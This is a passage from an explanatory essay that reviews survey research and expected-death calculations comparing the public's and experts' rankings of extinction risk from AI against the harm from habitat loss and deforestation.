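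If a disaster kills people over ten years, its victims live about five years longer on average than if they had all died at the start, and some have children in that time. That is a good reason to consider a sudden disaster somewhat worse when the death tolls are equal, but it doesn't show that people fear sudden disasters for this reason. Bodemer and colleagues say that their own ideas about where the fear comes from are speculative.

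The simulations are also a poor model of habitat loss. Their slow disasters end after ten years, whereas people could keep clearing forest for a century. One set of simulations included a carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support, but fixed it at 10,000 people. Habitat loss might lower that limit, as it does in Bologna and Aquino's model. A slow disaster that lowered it could be worse than a sudden one that left farms and forests intact.

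### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction would take away humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, which made recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and 100% dying. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted participants who chose the second difference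 as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the question. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, in samples of 1,251 British people and 855 Americans.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
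| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity has a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The answers were very different among 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. Of those who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad.

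The majority's answer makes sense if they were counting deaths, since going from no deaths to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future unless something reminds them of it. The reminder's statement that extinction would leave "no future for humanity" may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, although the statement is true by definition and a hint would not explain why the zebra version had a similar effect.

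These results help explain why specialists and the public can rank the same dangers differently. People who worry about AI usually have extinction in mind, while even severe habitat loss would probably leave survivors. Those who care most about humanity's future may put AI first, because they see a huge difference between a machine takeover that kills everyone and an ecological collapse that kills 80% of people. Those who judge disasters by the number of deaths may see little difference between the two.

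People were more likely to regard the loss of the last fifth as special for zebras than for humans. They may think of animal extinction as the disappearance of a species, and of human extinction as billions of individual deaths.

### How likelihood affects priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) investigated why people who think extinction is fairly likely don't make preventing it their top priority. In one of their surveys, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an earlier sample of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, and the median answer for how high that chance would have to be before preventing extinction deserved to come first was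 30%.

Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold. They asked some of their 1,000 participants to think first about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and then about one that would kill everyone on Earth. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and these participants' median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who had not thought about the city. But the exercise didn't make people give extinction higher priority relative to issues such as healthcare.

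In another experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities were no different from those of the other participants, but the lesson lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the lesson.

Priorities therefore seem to depend on more than probability. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future, but they didn't test this closely. If they are right, new evidence that AI is more dangerous might change people's estimates and still leave AI low on their list of priorities. None of the issues in these studies was environmental, so we can't tell from them whether people would rank habitat loss higher because it is happening now. The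 questions also didn't specify how quickly extinction would happen, and participants were about equally likely to imagine it as sudden or gradual.

A test of campaign messages supports the same conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act. The researchers, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, were studying which messages mobilise people, not which danger people consider greatest. Still, if dread were enough to make an issue a priority, the messages about extinction should have done better.

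### Whether one worry displaces another

Richards and colleagues argued in their Noema essay that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing problems such as climate change, because attention is limited. Other critics make the same argument about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various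 outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. In the second, those who had read the headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

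The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people stop caring about AI's present harms, but they can't show what years of news coverage would do. Participants could also give every danger a high score, so a conflict between their concerns might appear only if they had to divide money or choose one priority.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that distraction could occur in individual opinions or among the groups that lobby governments, but that he sees little sign of either. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

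The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts that people will worry less about the environment when something else worries them more. Some researchers saw this effect when concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was another chance to test the hypothesis.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents' ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures, and fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale on the other. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat than COVID-19 to the future of the world, while 33% thought the opposite.

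But people were talking about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguish limited worry from limited attention in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses*. The British results fit the idea that attention is more limited than worry, so people can talk about one danger less without thinking it has become less serious.

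This was not a controlled experiment, and other events, such as large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, may have kept concern high. Evensen and colleagues also asked about beliefs more than emotions. Other studies had different results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed, and mentions research in which concern about climate change fell during wars.

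Nobody seems to have tested whether stories about AI extinction reduce concern about forests or wildlife. Hoes and Gilardi came close, because they also measured how important people thought other social issues were, but the main text of their article doesn't give the result. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning people to see stories about AI or an unrelated subject, then asking them to divide a fixed budget among AI safety, conservation and other causes, which would measure priorities as well as worry.

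### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found how much the answer format matters when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post by Bridget Williams and FRI. They first gave estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in X in a "1-in-X chance".

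| Outcome by 2100 | Median percentage | The same figure as odds | Median when FRI asked for odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

In the second survey, the median estimate was 750,000 times lower for extinction from any cause and 600,000 times lower for extinction from AI. Few people can have changed their minds that much. More likely, many had only a vague sense that extinction was possible but improbable, and chose a number that looked suitably small. When people think in whole percentages, the smallest number above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million.

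Besides changing the format, FRI gave people ten examples of probabilities before asking for odds, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. Those examples may have lowered people's answers. To separate the two effects, FRI could give the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), or ask for odds after more ordinary examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

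Odds can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is greater than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends giving figures in more than one format, such as "5%, or five out of every 100 people". But it adds that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, so percentages are not necessarily the more accurate way to ask about extinction.

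Specialists who have thought about these probabilities for years would probably be less affected, as an FRI employee suggested when commenting on the result. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of 1,000, it would fall to about 1 in 33,000.

The relative sizes of the estimates changed far less. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. On this evidence, people's rankings of dangers may be more reliable than the probabilities they give, as long as every danger appears in the same format. Comparing one survey's percentage for AI with another survey's odds for ecological collapse would be a serious mistake, because the format alone could make AI look hundreds of thousands of times more dangerous.

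### A public talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's views changed over an evening in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

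Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies developed AI largely without interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, although the mean rose by only about six percentage points. Most people didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher answer afterwards | Gave a lower answer afterwards |
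|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers would plausibly change their minds most, because they had heard fewer of the arguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

Unlike the experiments, this study had no control group. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and were already far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Some may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, even though their answers were anonymous. The answer options could also have influenced the results, since six of the seven ranges were above 5%, and the lowest covered both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

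Even a carefully controlled version would show only that the talk made people more worried, not that their worry was justified. Coleman and colleagues' lesson lowered estimates of extinction risk and the Harvard talk seems to have raised them, but these changes don't show which group ended up closer to the truth. To tell, we would need to examine what each group had learned about the danger.

The same applies to dread. If people fear AI partly because it is unfamiliar and hard to control, their fear isn't necessarily exaggerated, because such a technology may well be dangerous. Habitat loss can do serious damage even if it frightens no one.

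## Problems in putting both risks on one scale

The most obvious common scale for the two dangers is expected deaths, the death toll multiplied by its probability. Deciding what to include is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### Expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. These give

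8.2 billion × 0.0038 ≈ 31 million expected deaths

8.2 billion × 0.03 ≈ 246 million expected deaths.

For habitat loss, suppose that the extra heat from clearing tropical forests kills 28,000 people a year. (This number is an assumption for the example.) Over the 74 years to 2100, that comes to

28,000 × 74 ≈ 2.1 million deaths.

By this count, AI is about 15 times as bad as the heat if the superforecasters are right, and almost 120 times as bad if the experts are. The two would be equally bad if the probability of extinction from AI were about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. If it were one in a million, the heat would be worse. If the heat killed ten times as many people as assumed here, the probability at which they are equal would rise to 0.25%, still below the superforecasters' median.

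### What the calculation leaves out

The total for habitat loss counts only deaths from heat. It leaves out floods, landslides and failed harvests and, most importantly, the chance of a much larger disaster. A 1% chance that habitat loss causes a famine that kills a tenth of humanity would add 8.2 million expected deaths, four times as many as heat. If the chance were about 3.5%, the total for habitat loss would equal the superforecasters' figure for AI. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so the calculation omits it and compares the worst possible outcome of AI with one of the milder effects of habitat loss.

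The figure for AI is also incomplete because it leaves out disasters that most people would survive. Neither total accounts for benefits, such as the food farmers grow on cleared forest land or the lives AI might help doctors save.

A count of human deaths leaves out the loss of other species. Greaves thinks it plausible that human extinction would be a much greater loss than the extinction of another species, partly because only people have the intelligence to develop advanced technology and perhaps settle beyond the Earth. Even someone who agrees has to weigh a small chance of losing humanity against the near-certain loss of many other species, and there is no accepted measure of how much other species are worth relative to people.

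Including future generations changes the result far more. If extinction would prevent a trillion people from being born, a 1-in-500,000 chance of extinction from AI would mean an expected loss of about two million lives, roughly as many as from the heat. If the future had infinite value, any chance of extinction would outweigh any finite harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the loss from being wrong is infinite. Infinite values wouldn't settle the ranking, because if habitat loss also had some tiny chance of ending humanity, both dangers would be infinitely bad.

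The probability is also uncertain, and the highest estimate largely determines the average. If someone thinks 3% and 0.003% are equally likely to be right, the average is 1.5%, which is half the high estimate and 500 times the low one. The mean is still the correct number for calculating expected deaths, although Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The main danger is giving the 3% estimate equal weight without a good reason.

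### Three different rankings

Adding nuclear war to the comparison shows more clearly how much the ranking method matters. The table uses the superforecasters' medians and the assumed number of heat deaths.

| Danger | Chance by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from deforestation | Nearly 100% | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | 4% | 820 million | 33 million |
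| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 8.2 billion | 31 million |

The three dangers rank in a different order in each column of numbers. Heat from deforestation is the most certain, nuclear war has the most expected deaths, and AI has the worst outcome. Nuclear war's lead in expected deaths is so small that raising the estimate for AI from 0.38% to 0.41% would put AI ahead.

Ranking the risks by their worst cases is the least stable method, because the result depends on how far-fetched a case someone is willing to consider. Habitat loss would rank level with AI if one counted Kemp's imagined future, in which ecological damage helps to kill the last human.

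Ranking the two risks may not be necessary. Seth Baum writes in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020) that estimating a risk arguably matters only when the estimate affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is large or small. Kemp thinks most measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions are like this, since they also improve health and energy security. Protecting forests is often harder, because someone has to give up the farmland or timber.

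When money is limited, people do have to choose, but the size of each danger is still the wrong thing to compare. Suppose that a billion dollars could either lower the probability of extinction from AI from 0.38% to 0.37% or halve the deaths from deforestation heat. The first would prevent 820,000 expected deaths and the second about a million. Spending the money on the smaller danger would then save more lives. (The effects of the spending are invented.)

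### Counting the same deaths twice

Each row of the table is based on the assumption that a disaster has one cause. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) notes, as Kemp does, that global catastrophes tend to have several causes.

In the earlier example, a war starts after failing ecosystems cause hunger and two governments give AI systems control of their weapons. Suppose that a border conflict also contributes, the war would kill a billion people, and its chance this century is 1%, which means 10 million expected deaths. The table shows how far removing one of the causes would lower that chance.

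| Cause removed | Remaining chance of the war | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological damage | 0.4% | 6 million |
| AI control of weapons | 0.3% | 7 million |
| The border conflict | 0.1% | 9 million |

The last column adds up to 22 million, although only 10 million deaths were expected. Each of the three numbers is correct, but they shouldn't be added together. Most of these wars need all three causes, so removing any one of them would save many of the same people. For the same reason, AI can be responsible for 70% of the danger and ecological damage for more than 30%.

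Ending the ecological damage would prevent 60% of the expected deaths, so it would be misleading for a researcher to give each cause a third of the deaths just to make the shares add up. A forecast that allows only one cause would probably leave out the ecological damage.

Adding the probabilities of unrelated dangers can also cause double counting. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of causing human extinction, the total chance is 75%, not the 100% you get by adding them, because people can go extinct only once. The difference is negligible when each probability is a few percent.

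### Measurement and judgement

The evidence for the two dangers seems to differ in kind, because people can measure cleared forest but have to rely on judgement for a machine takeover. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources that estimated the likelihood of existential hazards, and 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or argument. These included every source on AI.

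They also rated ten methods of making such estimates. The table shows five of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
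| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High |

Baum noticed that the methods with better results were generally harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but stressed that the right kind of claim depends on the context.

Estimates based on data still require judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Bologna and Aquino's model of forests and population is closer to that simple model than to the large models used for the climate. Any estimate of the probability that habitat loss will end humanity would therefore rest mostly on judgement, as the AI estimates do.

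Recorded deaths wouldn't help compare the two risks. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They describe three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can calculate it from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. A forecaster can also use a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has an equivalent model of technology and government. The third way is personal judgement, which might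 still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

Their most original argument is that a good record can't show whether someone overestimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a number below 1%. The forecasters differ only on rare events, and only slightly, so their scores are almost the same. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts it takes to tell them apart is roughly

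1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

These are two standard ways of scoring forecasts. With ε at 0.01, the first would require about a hundred million forecasts and the second about a trillion.

This error could determine whether AI or habitat loss ranks as the greater risk. A 1% chance of extinction from AI means 82 million expected deaths, far more than the assumed number of heat deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,200, far fewer. No realistic record of past forecasts could show which forecaster to believe.

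Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom should be able to justify it to those who disagree, and that a guess is a poor justification. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and think governments can usefully forecast more ordinary things, such as AI's effects on jobs.

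The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is a reader's comment under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Their claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk also needs support. If good policies have to work when the danger is negligible, they should also work when it is high. A government that does nothing is still acting as if the risk is low enough to accept.

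The estimates are too weak to show that AI is 15 times as bad as another risk, but a decision may depend only on whether the risk exceeds a threshold. In the expected-deaths comparison, that threshold is a 0.025% chance of extinction from AI. Three quarters of the tournament's AI experts gave at least 0.25%, ten times the threshold. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish from zero on a graph, so some of them may well have been below the threshold.

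### Separating ignorance from chance

A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has one. But the other three sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

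Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests giving three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that something will happen (C), the strength of the evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing C by C + N recovers the probability of 1/3. Adding C and I gives 4/6, which Lohn calls the plausibility of a star.

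Two people can therefore give the same probability and mean very different things. Lohn shows that a 25% chance of extinction from AI could come from someone with no ignorance (C = 0.25, N = 0.75) or from someone with hardly any evidence either way (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996).

This would make a comparison with habitat loss more honest. The claim that habitat loss is doing harm would have a C close to 1, while the claims that AI or habitat loss will kill everyone would both have a low C and high ignorance. But these numbers might not produce a ranking, because almost any unprecedented disaster looks plausible when there is little evidence against it. People would still have to decide how much to worry about a poorly understood danger.

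### How the deadline changes the ranking

In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million, which is about 8,200 expected deaths with today's population. The assumed 28,000 heat deaths a year from deforestation would total 224,000 over the same eight years. By the superforecasters' estimates, deforestation is the greater danger until 2030, but AI is the greater danger until 2100. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 in 5,000, or 1.6 million expected deaths, so by their estimates AI is the greater danger in both periods.

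Much longer periods cause other problems. At the current rate, people would clear an area equal to all of today's forest in about 380 years, so nobody can assume the same rate for the next thousand years. Forecasts also become less reliable further into the future. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters did much worse when predicting events more than 12 months away, though it isn't clear whether anyone could do better.

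The risk of extinction from AI also lowers the expected number of heat deaths, because people killed by AI can't later die from heat. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, as Hubinger's estimate for the next decade implies, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving to 2100, and the expected number of heat deaths would fall from 2.1 million to about 1.5 million.

Any long forecast also depends on what people do in the meantime. The deforestation calculation assumes that people do nothing to reduce the deaths, while an AI forecast usually includes the forecaster's guess about how well people will control AI. This difference makes AI look less dangerous by comparison. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this is hard to correct. Researchers can imagine a world that does nothing about carbon emissions, but it is difficult to say what AI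 development without any safety work would look like, since companies make AI systems controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask.

### Who counts as an expert

People often become specialists in a danger because it already worries them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this inflates the estimates for AI. Many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that may find it easier to believe that AI could destroy everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting has a similar problem, because worries about existential risk may draw people to it. They don't measure the size of the effect.

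Averaging more opinions doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. The "wisdom of crowds" relies on independent mistakes cancelling out, but the mistakes of specialists who read the same papers and attend the same conferences are not independent.

Ecologists probably also chose their field out of concern, but for many the concern is about wildlife. That concern might make them exaggerate the danger to other species without affecting their views on human extinction. They may even dismiss human extinction too quickly, as some disease experts seem to have done with extreme pandemics.

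Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about the chance of a natural disease killing a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that roughly agreed. One still called it impossible, but could now explain why, saying that public health measures would always prevent it.

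Differences between AI specialists' estimates and ecologists' could therefore reflect the two professions more than the dangers. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, which might reduce this problem if a panel included both groups. The experts answer questions separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. People with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone can then revise their own. Anonymity could particularly help experts like Manheim's, who were unwilling to be quoted because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.
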